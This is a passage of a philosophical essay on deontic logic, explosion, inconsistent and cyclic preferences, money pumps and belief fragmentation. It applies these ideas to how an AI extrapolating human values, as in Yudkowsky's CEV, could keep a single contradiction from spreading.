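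A common response to the argument from deontic consistency is to reject inheritance. This protects deontic consistency only if duties never conflict over a single act. If the surgeon ought to kill the patient and ought not to kill him, these duties violate deontic consistency even without inheritance. Goble thinks it unlikely that anyone would allow conflicts between different acts but not over the same one.

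The remaining option is to deny that there are dilemmas, which McConnell favours. In his example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch comes across an accident. The duty to help the victim overrides the promise, so all things considered the person has only one duty. Cases where two duties are equally strong are harder to explain this way. For example, if two people are drowning and I can save only one, neither duty overrides the other. Opponents of dilemmas usually answer that my duty is to save one or the other.

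Some defenders of dilemmas reply that Sartre's student would feel remorse whatever he did, which suggests that he would have done something wrong either way. McConnell answers that the student might feel only regret, which is appropriate whenever something good is lost. The encyclopedia gives the example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, amputates his leg without enough anaesthetic. She regrets the pain she causes, but she has done nothing wrong.

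The same distinction applies to the transplant set. If the surgeon holds s and n as considerations to weigh, not as final duties, the two can conflict without contradicting each other, but someone still has to weigh them.

### Why blocking the crude form is not enough

The five-line derivation passed through a duty to do the impossible. It is tempting to ban that step by allowing aggregation only when a person could fulfil both duties together. Hilpinen and McNamara present an argument by the logician Leendert van der Torre that this hardly helps. Suppose that Sartre's student ought to stay with his mother and ought not to stay with her, and consider burning down the recruiting office, which neither duty mentions:

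1. O(he stays)
2. O(he does not stay)
3. O(he stays or burns down the office) (from 1, by inheritance)
4. O(he stays or burns down the office, and he does not stay) (from 2 and 3, by restricted aggregation)
5. O(he burns down the office) (from 4, by inheritance)

Line 4 respects the restriction, because he could satisfy both parts by leaving home and burning down the office. For an act he can perform only at home, such as cooking his mother's dinner, the argument works if we swap lines 1 and 2. Every possible act is compatible with staying or with not staying, so all of them are obligatory. This is the disjunctive syllogism from the transplant derivation, carried out inside the operator O.

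The restricted logic avoids deontic explosion as first defined because it never makes a contradiction obligatory. But people choose only among possible acts, so this doesn't help them. Goble therefore looked for weaker forms of explosion that a logic of conflicting duties should also avoid, and Strasser and colleagues discuss three. Each starts from a conflict, OA and O¬A.

- Every B that is not self-contradictory is obligatory.
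- For every B, either OB or O¬B.
- For every B, either OB or O¬B, provided that there is also some duty without a conflict (OC and ¬O¬C).

The restricted logic fails the first of these tests. In a logic that fails the second, nothing is optional. The student would have either a duty to put on his left shoe first or a duty not to, with no way to tell which. This is less absurd than a duty to burn down the office, but an AI acting on such values could no longer be indifferent about any choice.

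The last form is the most relevant to real people, because nobody's values consist of a single conflict. A logic might avoid the second form when the premises contain only a conflict, and then fail as soon as someone adds an ordinary duty. The surgeon also thinks that she ought to keep her promises, and if nothing conflicts with that duty, it is enough to meet the condition.

Goble's chapter includes another variant, which can arise even without inheritance. In some logics, a conflict over staying at home implies that the student ought to stay *and* burn down the office. These logics have no rule for inferring a duty to do each of two things from a duty to do both, so he cannot conclude that he ought to burn down the office. The combined duty is still very odd, since the conflict has nothing to do with the office.

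### Do our values extend to everything they imply?

Nearly all of these derivations use inheritance, and there are reasons to doubt it that have nothing to do with conflicts. In 1941 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross observed that "you post the letter" implies "you post the letter or burn it". By inheritance, if you ought to post the letter, you ought to post it or burn it. This sounds wrong because it suggests that burning the letter would be a way of doing something you ought to do.

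One defence is that the conclusion is true but misleading. If a friend is in Paris, it is true that she is in Paris or Rome, but saying so would be unhelpful. Likewise, a person who burns the letter satisfies the weaker duty but still violates the duty to post it. But van der Torre's argument takes the same step at line 3, from "he ought to stay" to "he ought to stay or burn down the office". When duties conflict, the weaker duty can combine with others to produce a real demand.

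The Good Samaritan paradox, which Arthur Prior published in 1958, is harder to dismiss. Suppose Jones ought to help Smith, whom a robber has attacked. "Jones helps Smith, whom a robber has attacked" implies "a robber has attacked Smith", so by inheritance it ought to be that a robber has attacked Smith.

Some philosophers reply that the duty is conditional: *if* a robber has attacked Smith, Jones ought to help him. The attack is then a circumstance and not part of what ought to happen. A variant by the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist is harder to answer this way. When robbers enter a bank, the guard ought to know that they are there. Nobody can know something false, so by inheritance the robbers ought to be there. Their presence is difficult to treat as a mere circumstance, because it is what the guard ought to know.

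Some ethical theories reject inheritance for a different reason. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses Michael Zimmerman's example of a man whose former girlfriend has invited him to her wedding. He could accept and behave well, which would be best. But if he accepted, he would in fact behave badly, which would be worse than staying away. Actualists judge an act by what would happen if the person did it. On that view, he ought to accept and behave well, but it is not the case that he ought to accept. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him.

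Inheritance is hard to give up altogether, because practical reasoning would be nearly impossible without the inferences it allows. For example, if I ought to keep an appointment in New York, and can do so only by travelling there, then I ought to travel there. In *Inheritance*, Blumberg and Hawthorne (2021) find one observation that casts doubt on the principle and another that strongly supports it, and argue that existing accounts of "ought" do not reconcile them.

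Keeping only the harmless cases is also difficult. Suppose we allow just the step from "you ought to do A and B" to "you ought to do A". It seems beyond dispute that if Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song at a party, he ought to tell a joke. But "you post the letter" is logically equivalent to "you post the letter or burn it, and you post the letter". If we may replace a sentence with an equivalent one, the restricted rule still lets us derive a duty to post the letter or burn it from the duty to post it.

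The oldest objections are about the will. In the twelfth century, Peter of Poitiers noted that a sinner who wills to repent of a sin does not will to be guilty of it, although nobody can repent of a sin without being guilty. Stephen Langton gave the example of a man who wills to visit his sick father. The visit implies that his father is sick, but the man does not want him to be. Inheritance therefore seems even less plausible for wishes and values than for duties. People may want the means to their ends, but they often do not want the circumstances that make those ends necessary.

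An extrapolation can avoid these conclusions if it keeps "ought" or "wants" inside the sentences it records. Classical logic alone does not let us infer "he wants his father to be sick" from "he wants to visit his sick father". But suppose an AI left out "wants" and recorded only what people want, as in the case of the dieter and her cake, and counted every consequence of that list as something they want. Inheritance and aggregation would then hold automatically, even if nobody had chosen them, and a single pair of conflicting wishes would make everything desirable.

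## Do inconsistent preferences collapse in the same way?

An AI could record a person's values as preferences, as economists usually do, instead of as sentences about what she ought to do. Some arguments conclude that one inconsistency among her preferences can also ruin all her other preferences, even though a preference for tea over coffee does not seem to imply anything about the moon.

### Preference explosion

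A dieter may want to eat a slice of cake and also want not to eat it. Pref(A) means "she prefers A to not-A".

1. Pref(she eats the cake)
2. Pref(she does not eat the cake)
3. It is not the case that Pref(she eats the cake). (from 2, because preferring not-A implies not preferring A)
4. Pref(she eats the cake) or Pref(her house burns down) (from 1)
5. Pref(her house burns down) (from 3 and 4)

The last two lines repeat the end of the transplant derivation, but line 3 is new. It turns the dieter's two previously consistent wants into a contradiction, much as deontic consistency does with duties.

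One response is to accept lines 1 to 4 and reject disjunctive syllogism, the rule behind line 5. On this view, the rule looks valid because it is reliable for people with consistent preferences, but it fails for the dieter. This means adopting a paraconsistent logic, a weaker logic that blocks explosion.

A less drastic response is to question line 3. It is easiest to defend if preferring A means that the dieter would certainly choose A over not-A. Nobody can be certain to choose both, so line 3 follows. But then lines 1 and 2 cannot both be true, because a dieter who wavers is not certain to choose either. If a preference is instead a felt attraction, lines 1 and 2 can both be true, but line 3 fails, because being drawn to refuse the cake doesn't stop her from being drawn to eat it. So the argument works only if "prefer" means one thing in lines 1 and 2 and something else in line 3.

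Often the conflict disappears once we specify the circumstances in which each preference holds. A dieter may prefer to eat the cake when she smells it and prefer to refuse it when she thinks about her health. But the conflict remains if she has both preferences at the same moment. We could say that such a person is two agents who disagree, but then we would need some way to count the agents in a person.

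### What a cycle does to a ranking

The derivation compares each option only with its own negation, but preferences usually rank many options. Economists write x ≥ y for "x is at least as good as y" and treat a person's preferences as a list of such pairs. The person strictly prefers x to y (x > y) if the list contains x ≥ y but not y ≥ x, and is indifferent if it contains both. A conflict between two options therefore appears in the list as a tie, and line 3 is then harmless and true by definition.

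Lists of preferences have a version of deductive closure. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, define the *transitive closure* of a list as every comparison x ≥ y for which a chain of listed comparisons leads from x to y. Transitive closure meets the same three conditions as Cn, but it never adds a comparison between options that no chain connects.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar (A) and two (B), or between two and three (C). When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers the sweeter taste. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A fourth option is a cup of coffee with salt in it (D), which she likes less than any of the others.

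The closure contains B ≥ A, because a chain runs from B through C to A. It contains C ≥ B and A ≥ C for the same reason, so all three cups are tied and she no longer prefers any of them to another. But D stays at the bottom, because she does not consider the salted coffee at least as good as anything else, so no chain starts from it.

The result is similar if we record the transplant set as preferences. The principle of saving the most lives favours killing the healthy patient over sparing him, and the principle against killing favours the reverse, so the two options are tied. Killing all six patients is still worse than either, and keeping promises is still better than breaking them. An AI with these preferences would have no guidance about the operation but would otherwise behave normally. In classical logic, by contrast, the same conflict implied that the surgeon ought to kill everyone.

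Even many inconsistencies can stay within groups of options and leave the ranking between the groups intact. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, imagine many gourmets who reach no consensus about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The overall ranking is then reliable between the groups but unreliable within them. Relatedly, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves that if a person prefers every option in one group to every option in the other, removing the cycles from her preferences with as few changes as possible leaves the preferred group on top.

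A cycle can still include very different options. Arrhenius's five populations form a cycle, since each is at least as good as the one before and the first is better than the last. Transitive closure makes all five equally good, even though everyone in the first has a life worth living and the third includes people with terrible lives.

All this assumes that the AI stores comparisons as pairs and adds only what transitivity requires. Suppose it instead stored the sentences "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", along with the rules that "better than" is transitive and that nothing is better than itself. Together, these sentences are contradictory, so in classical logic they imply every sentence, including "salted coffee is best".

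### How a wrong price can spread

Money can spread an inconsistency much further. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Four apples are worth $4 at the first price, and $4 is worth two apples at the second, so four apples are as good to her as two. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth both two apples and one.

She can also start with one apple, exchange it for $2 and buy an apple for $1, which leaves her with an apple and $1. Since she was indifferent at every step, this is no better to her than the apple alone. After 300,000 rounds, an apple and $300,000 are no better than an apple. If a house is worth $300,000 to her, then an apple and a house are no better than an apple. The same reasoning applies to every other good that has a price in dollars, so her preferences come close to explosion.

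The argument assumes that indifference carries over from one step to the next, which is doubtful. Bossert and Suzumura mention R. Duncan Luce's example of coffee and sugar, in which people cannot perceive small differences. If each cup has one more grain of sugar than the one before, a person may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet care a great deal about the difference between the first cup and the last.

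Both prices must also hold however many apples and dollars she has. Most people value a first apple more than a hundredth. If she would pay $2 for one apple and $1 for each further apple, her preferences are consistent. They are also consistent if an apple is worth $2 to her only when she is hungry.

Finally, the inconsistency spreads only to things she would exchange for money. If no sum could compensate her for betraying a friend, then no chain of preferences connects money to the betrayal, and her inconsistent preferences about groceries don't affect her loyalty.

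The coffee drinker's cycle can spread in the same way. She prefers A to B, so she would presumably still prefer A if it cost her a cent. Suppose she would, however much money she has. Then A with a cent less is better than B, which is better than C, which is better than A. By transitive closure, A with a cent less is at least as good as A, and after 500 rounds so is A with $5 less. If she would also accept the salted coffee in place of A when given $5, the salted coffee is tied with A. It stayed at the bottom earlier only because her preferences did not involve money.

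Closure makes two options equally good when a chain of preferences runs from each to the other. In classical logic, sentences can always be connected, because "or" can join any sentence to any other. Preferences are connected only where the person compares things, and prices create many such connections. An AI that put a price on everything a person cares about could therefore turn a small inconsistency into a general one. The inconsistency might have stayed small if the AI had left some things uncompared.

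The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a test for such inconsistencies in 1976. Preferences are *Suzumura consistent* if, whenever a chain leads from x to y, the person does not strictly prefer y to x. This condition is weaker than transitivity because it lets her leave options uncompared. Suzumura proved that preferences pass the test exactly when the missing comparisons can be filled in to give a complete, transitive ranking without overturning any strict preference. The coffee drinker and the apple owner both fail, the latter because a chain leads from an apple to an apple and a dollar, but she would rather have the extra dollar. The test does not distinguish an inconsistency confined to three cups of coffee from one that spreads to houses.

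### Does an inconsistent person have a reason to change?

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose the coffee drinker has the cup with one lump. She prefers three lumps, so she pays a cent to swap. She pays another cent to swap three lumps for two, and another to swap two for one. She now has the cup she started with and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Bossert and Suzumura explain that if a person will exchange one thing for another whenever the new one is at least as good, Suzumura consistency is exactly what prevents a money pump.

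But this pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows which offers are coming, she can see that accepting the second will lead her to accept the third and end up with her original cup and less money. She therefore takes the first offer, refuses the second and keeps the cup with three lumps, which she prefers to the one she had. Gustafsson describes another pump that works even on people with foresight:

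1. The trader offers to let her keep her one-lump cup for a cent and make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her two lumps in exchange for her cup.
3. If she refuses again, he will offer her three lumps.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take three lumps because she prefers them to one. The second offer is therefore really a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between two lumps and her own cup with a cent less, and she prefers her own cup. So she pays the cent, although she could have kept the cup for nothing by refusing all three offers.

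Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, and that preferences are irrational if they would force you to do so in at least one possible situation. He does not argue that such traders are common or that consistent preferences are useful. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics have disputed both that cyclic preferences lead to exploitation and that being exploitable makes them irrational. He adds that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preferences, not other failures of transitivity.

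Another objection is that the coffee drinker has no evident reason to regret the loss. She paid three cents for three swaps, and by her own standards each swap was worth the price. Why should she give up her cyclic preferences because she lost money, rather than accept the loss because she liked the swaps? The problem is worse if the inconsistency has spread through prices, because she is then implicitly indifferent between all sums of money and has no more reason to become consistent than to become less so.

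In practice, she would probably notice after three swaps that she had the same cup and less money, and stop. She also prefers to have more money, and she can satisfy more of her preferences if she gets into the habit of noticing when they work against each other. This is a plausible account of how people become more consistent. But it relies on her still caring about the three cents, and she does so only because she has not drawn out everything that her preferences imply. If an AI drew out all those implications first, it could erase the preference that gave her a reason to repair the inconsistency.

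### What do coherence theorems prove?

If inconsistent agents always lose out by their own standards, we might expect capable AI systems to become consistent on their own. AI safety researchers have often supported this idea by citing "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing strategies that are worse by its own standards than others it could have chosen. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still offers such theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise utility, and gives the example of an agent that pays to trade its way around a cycle of preferences.

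Critics reply that no theorem says this. The best-known candidate is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which proves that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z.
- Independence: if you prefer x to y, you also prefer a chance of x to the same chance of y, when the alternative is the same in both gambles.
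- Continuity: if you prefer x to y and y to z, then some gamble between x and z is better than y, and another is worse.

Exploitation is not part of the theorem. Money pumps may give us reasons to accept the axioms, but they rest on disputable premises. Gustafsson himself thinks there are convincing money pumps for the first three axioms but only something close to one for continuity.

Defenders of coherence arguments answer that the critics define "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One can easily prove, for example, that an agent with a price for every possible swap has no cyclic preferences if nobody can pump money from it. But such an agent already has complete preferences, and completeness is the axiom that critics doubt most.

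Researchers also disagree about what these arguments imply for AI. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that they do not show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, in the sense of consistently making certain outcomes more likely. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that they create at least some pressure in that direction. But coherent preferences need not be good. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger AI models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals.

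People often violate completeness without seeming irrational. Suppose a woman cannot decide between working as a nurse and as a violinist, and a slightly higher salary for one job doesn't settle the matter. If the two jobs had been equally good to her, the extra money would have decided it. So she has a gap in her preferences rather than being indifferent.

A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering to swap her nursing job for the violinist's job, and then to swap that for the nursing job at a slightly lower salary. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet if she accepts both she ends up worse off. Gustafsson counts this as evidence against the gap. If the pair of choices is irrational, he argues, something must be wrong with one of the choices or with the preferences behind them. But her preferences did not force her to accept either swap. She can protect herself by never taking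 an option worse than one she has already turned down. She can do this without ever acting against her preferences if she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Under Bossert and Suzumura's definition she would not make even the first swap, because she does not consider the violinist's job at least as good as the nursing job.

If gaps in a preference ranking are acceptable, an AI can record some conflicts of value more safely. Someone who cannot rank killing the healthy patient against sparing him need not have two opposing preferences. If the AI records no comparison between the two options, it creates no cycle that could spread to other preferences.

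Current methods make such gaps hard to record. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to align AI systems with human values generally come from people who must choose one of two options and cannot say that the two are incomparable. This can make a fully rational person look less than rational. For example, the woman with two possible careers might choose the violinist's job over the nursing job at the higher salary on one day, and the nursing job at the lower salary over the violinist's job on another. She also prefers the higher nursing salary to the lower one. An AI that treated all three as strict preferences would wrongly record her preferences as cyclic.

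## Would a person reasoning from inconsistent values end up endorsing everything?

In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege to point out that one of the axioms of Frege's system led to a contradiction. Frege had believed the axiom for years, so by the rule of explosion his beliefs had implied every sentence, including "the moon is made of cheese". He didn't believe that sentence before or after he read the letter, and he responded to the contradiction by trying to repair the system. Sgaravatti mentions Frege as someone who had inconsistent beliefs without being irrational.

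People with inconsistent values behave in much the same way. The woman with the transplant set doesn't conclude that the surgeon ought to break all her promises, and wouldn't even if someone showed her the derivation. If an AI extrapolates her values by improving her reasoning, we need to know what stops her from drawing that conclusion now, and whether it still would after the improvements.

### Why people don't infer everything that follows

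A valid argument doesn't oblige anyone to accept its conclusion. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, describes reasoning as a procedure for changing one's view, which can mean giving up old beliefs as well as adding new ones. By modus ponens, q always follows from p and "if p, then q". But someone who believes both premises sometimes shouldn't come to believe q. If q is absurd, they should probably give up one of the premises.

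We would expect this of the woman with the transplant set. When she reaches "the surgeon ought to kill the healthy patient", she may well begin to doubt that surgeons ought always to do what saves the most lives. If she gives up that principle, she removes the contradiction before drawing anything else from it.

Harman also points out that memory is limited, so it would be irrational to fill it with trivial consequences. We can believe without effort that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, because our other beliefs obviously imply it, but we have no reason to store it. The derivation of explosion needs a trivial consequence of this kind, "the surgeon ought to kill the patient or ought to break all her promises". Someone thinking about transplants would have no reason to form that belief.

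Harman thinks that a person who notices a contradiction and can't see how to remove it should, at least sometimes, live with it and try to keep it isolated. He thinks this is the right attitude for most people to take to many paradoxes. Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, also says that checking all of one's beliefs for consistency is computationally intractable and that it isn't normally rational to spend much effort on it.

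Harman's 1984 paper is mainly about beliefs, though he notes that reasoning also changes people's plans and desires. His points seem to apply at least as well to moral principles, which people often revise when they dislike their implications.

### Beliefs that never meet

Another explanation is that people rarely use all their beliefs at once. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, gives an example from his life in Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but Lewis didn't believe everything. He explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping *fragments*, each consistent, that guided him in different situations. No fragment contained all three beliefs. One contained the belief about the street's direction, another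 contained the belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were roughly parallel.

We can divide the transplant set in the same way:

- When the woman thinks about emergency medicine, she uses s, "if s, then k" and c.
- When she thinks about murder, she uses n, "if n, then not k" and c.

She could draw every classical consequence of either fragment without ending up endorsing everything. The first implies that the surgeon ought to kill the patient, and that she ought to kill him or break all her promises. The second implies that it is not the case that the surgeon ought to kill him. To conclude that the surgeon ought to break all her promises, the reasoner would have to combine a sentence from each fragment, and she never does. On Lewis's account, she believes k and she believes not-k, but she doesn't believe "k and not-k".

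Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, gives an everyday example of someone failing to combine his beliefs. A man learns by email that severe weather has cancelled his afternoon classes, so he goes to the gym, finds it closed because of the weather, and slaps his forehead. He already had the information he needed to predict the closure. Robert Stalnaker used fragmentation to explain ordinary failures of inference like this one, as well as contradictions. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports his argument that people fail to believe everything that follows from their beliefs partly because those beliefs belong to separate states.

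Some philosophers object that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain. Even if they are right, people do fail to combine their beliefs, and an extrapolation that made them think harder would change that.

### The author who expects a mistake

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, suggests that inconsistent beliefs can be perfectly reasonable. In Lai's version, Anna writes a history book after years of study and believes every claim in it. She also knows that people make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one false claim. Each of her beliefs seems rational, but they can't all be true.

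Anna's modesty is sensible. Suppose her book makes 500 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1%. She therefore has excellent grounds for believing each claim and for disbelieving the single claim that joins them all with "and". If she closed her beliefs under logical consequence, she would have to believe that her book has no errors. Since she also believes that it has some, she would then have to believe everything else too, by explosion.

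The paradox suggests that rational beliefs need be neither closed nor consistent. Harman similarly concludes that any rational person who knows she is fallible should believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, so her beliefs as a whole are inconsistent.

The same can happen with values. Someone who knows how many decent people once defended slavery may suspect that at least one of her own moral convictions is badly wrong. Her convictions might be consistent with one another, but they can't all be true if her suspicion is also true. An AI that recorded the suspicion along with the convictions and closed the set under deduction would derive every sentence.

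Lai denies that Anna's beliefs are inconsistent. He argues that if she is an ordinary person, her beliefs are fragmented, and the demand for consistency applies only to a single unified system. If she is logically omniscient and can survey all her claims and their justifications at once, he argues, she has no reason left to expect a mistake. He compares her to someone who writes a book with only two claims. It would be absurd for that writer to add a preface saying the book contains a mistake while vividly remembering both claims and why she believes them.

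But the short book has about a 2% chance of containing an error, whereas Anna has almost certainly made one. Surveying 500 claims at once doesn't make the archives behind them more reliable, so more computing power alone would not remove Anna's reason for modesty, though more knowledge might.

### Is this a reason to reject explosion?

Some logicians take the behaviour of people like Frege as evidence that explosion is not a valid rule at all. Their argument runs as follows:

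1. People often have inconsistent beliefs.
2. If explosion is valid, those beliefs imply every sentence.
3. People ought to believe what their beliefs imply.
4. So these people ought to believe every sentence, which is absurd.

This argument depends on line 3, a *bridge principle*, which connects facts about logic to what people ought to believe. The philosopher Florian Steinberger examined the argument in 2016 and, as Sgaravatti reports, concluded that no bridge principle can support it, because each is either too strong to be plausible or too weak to yield the absurd conclusion. Line 3 is too strong, since someone whose beliefs imply an absurdity should usually revise them. A weaker principle would say that people ought not to believe the premises of a valid argument while rejecting its conclusion. A person can comply with that by giving up a premise, so it wouldn't require anyone to believe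 everything.

Two later defenders of the argument, Mark Pinder and Colin Caret, proposed an intermediate principle that people have *some* reason, which other considerations can defeat, to believe anything that follows from their beliefs. If explosion is also true, Frege had some reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese. Pinder thinks that Frege plainly had none, and that explosion is probably the faulty assumption. Caret notes that scientists who use inconsistent theories are selective about what they infer from them, and he thinks the best explanation is that explosion is false. A common example is Niels Bohr's inconsistent model of the atom, which nobody used to prove arbitrary claims about electrons.

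Sgaravatti answers that even if explosion is valid, scientists have good reason not to use it. To infer a conclusion properly, a person must respond to the form of the argument. Someone who used a contradiction to prove that the moon is made of cheese could therefore see that she could have proved the opposite in the same way. The argument gives her no indication of which is true, so any belief she based on it would be irrational. Sgaravatti says that if explosion does give her a reason, it is an *inert* one, because it is defeated as soon as she tries to use it. He prefers to deny that she has such a reason at all.

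He allows one kind of exception, for very long arguments in which a person might rely on a contradiction without noticing. Her conclusion would rest on bad premises, but she might not be careless or irrational, and it wouldn't be absurd to say that she had a reason for it from her own point of view.

A person with inconsistent beliefs can still reason from consistent subsets of those beliefs. Sgaravatti suggests someone who wants to keep explosion could say that people have some reason to believe whatever follows from any consistent subset of their beliefs. In the transplant set, s and "if s, then k" give the woman a reason to accept k, and n and "if n, then not k" give her a reason to reject it. No consistent subset gives her a reason to think the surgeon ought to break her promises.

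This needs a further safeguard. When Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed in a lecture that we should simply not draw conclusions from a contradiction, Alan Turing replied from the audience that one could get any conclusion without going through the contradiction. Suppose the woman infers "the surgeon ought to kill him or break all her promises" from k and adds it to her beliefs. This new belief is consistent with n and "if n, then not k", but together the three imply that the surgeon ought to break all her promises. To avoid this, she has to remember that her only ground for the new belief was k. People rarely face this problem because they don't collect pointless beliefs, but an AI that stored every consequence it found would face it constantly.

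### Closing a set or predicting a person

These accounts are about how people reason, whereas explosion is about what follows from a set of sentences. "What she would value if she reasoned better" can refer to either:

- On the *closure reading*, an AI takes the person's present commitments and adds everything that follows from them.
- On the *predictive reading*, it works out what she would in fact conclude if she knew more and thought for longer.

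Yudkowsky describes something closer to the predictive reading than the closure reading, though Isaac Levi's distinction between what people are committed to believing and what they believe makes the closure reading tempting. Asked how to extrapolate what people would think, Yudkowsky says the ideal is to find out what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you sit and think for a year, and looked at your opinions after you had grown up for fifty years. He wants this to be a simple factual question, which an AI could answer approximately from a detailed model of your mind.

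Explosion is a problem only for the closure reading. An AI that predicted the woman's reflections would predict that she notices the conflict over the transplant and either changes her mind or decides to live with it. It would not predict that she concludes surgeons ought to break their promises, because nobody reasons like that.

The drawback is that the result depends on her psychology. Unlike a deductive closure, her conclusions may depend on the order in which she considers the premises. Suppose she spends a month reading about patients who die waiting for organs, and then meets the argument from n. She might decide that the ban on killing has exceptions. If she had first read the diary of someone awaiting execution, she might instead have given up the principle of saving the most lives. Nothing guarantees that people choose what to revise in the same way each time.

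In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley experiment, telling participants to reflect did not reduce the influence of order, which is some evidence for such an effect. But the participants thought for only minutes. Fifty years of reflection might reduce the influence of order, or it might entrench the influence of whatever the person happened to consider first.

Yudkowsky expects some divergence. He imagines asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer in this version of the story, to learn enough to code a safe AI. Fred would need years of education, and Yudkowsky thinks different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. He calls this kind of unpredictability *spread* and wants CEV to estimate it and leave options open where the possible futures disagree. In the transplant case, an AI could predict what the woman would believe after hearing the arguments in many different orders. If she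 kept s in half of the orders and n in the other half, the AI would have no answer for the surgeon, but it could still report that she values keeping promises in nearly all of them.

### Does idealising remove the protection?

Several human limitations help prevent explosion. People forget, don't bother with trivial consequences, and keep conflicting beliefs apart. An extrapolation that made the woman think faster and consider every argument would remove these protections.

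But she could still change her mind. When Lewis finally put his three beliefs about Princeton together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest, rather than coming to believe everything. Sgaravatti's argument also applies to a perfect reasoner, because he sets aside the limits on people's cognitive abilities. Such a reasoner would see even more clearly than we do that a contradiction can prove anything and is therefore no guide to what is true.

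The AI has to let the idealised woman revise her commitments while she is still working out what they imply. If it defined her as logically omniscient while she still held the whole transplant set, she would believe everything by definition and would have no chance to notice the contradiction and reconsider.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga represent a state of mind by a family of credence functions, which record how confident a person is of various claims. Each function applies to a particular kind of choice. As the person's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available to her. On their theory, rationality often requires people to pursue trains of thought that unify their minds, but it doesn't require ordinary people to be logically omniscient. An extrapolation along these lines would bring the woman's fragments together gradually,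 so she could respond to each conflict as it came up.

The person may not resolve all her inconsistencies. After fifty years of reflection, she might still accept all of Arrhenius's conditions on population ethics and admit that she doesn't know which to give up. An AI that correctly predicted this would have an inconsistent list of values. If it then closed that list under classical logic in order to make plans, every conclusion would follow. So the AI must not only predict her opinions correctly but also be as careful as she is about what it infers from them.

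### Muddle, and when CEV stops

Yudkowsky's paper uses the term *muddle* for contradictory wishes, which include self-contradiction, inconsistency and cases where a person would be unhappy either way. In his example, you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Fred's wishes are also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B but would be indignant to find box A empty.

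Muddle is broader than logical contradiction. The predictions "if she gets a banana, she won't want it" and "if she doesn't get one, she will want one" can both be true, so an AI can record both without contradicting itself. Muddle also comes in degrees, and Yudkowsky wants it to reduce a wish's influence. A wish gains influence when many people's extrapolated wishes agree on it clearly and strongly, and loses influence when others oppose it, though muddled opposition reduces it less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

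This only makes sense if contradictions stay local. Under classical closure, anyone with a single contradiction would be completely muddled about everything. Almost everyone probably has one, so the measure could not distinguish between people or topics. On the predictive reading, the woman with the transplant set is muddled about the surgeon but perfectly clear about promises.

Even then, the rule could favour fanatics. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved clearly and strongly wants the surgeon to go ahead. Most people find both principles compelling, so their opposition might count for less, although their uncertainty may reflect a better understanding of the problem. Another of Yudkowsky's rules would partly correct this. He wants muddle to weaken wishes for an action more than wishes against it, so that objections can more easily stop CEV from acting.

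When spread and muddle together make people's wishes too chaotic, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity's wishes as a whole are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and he would let the programmers try only a few plausible definitions of "want" before giving up.

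He calls these measures ad hoc and expects to replace them. Two days after first writing the essay, he revised it. He kept the ban on forcing an answer, but now treated the rules about how much weight wishes receive as possible rules for a later arrangement, because requiring too much agreement at the start could make the programmers' first design hard to replace.

The ban is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the AI can detect contradictions. If checking a whole set of beliefs for consistency is as hard as Harman says, even a powerful AI might miss a contradiction among millions of commitments and act on a conclusion that depends on it. But an AI that stopped reasoning at every contradiction it found would probably stop on almost everyone's values. To be useful, it needs some way to set aside the question of the surgeon and keep reasoning from the rest of the woman's values.

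## Can a weaker logic keep the conflict from spreading?

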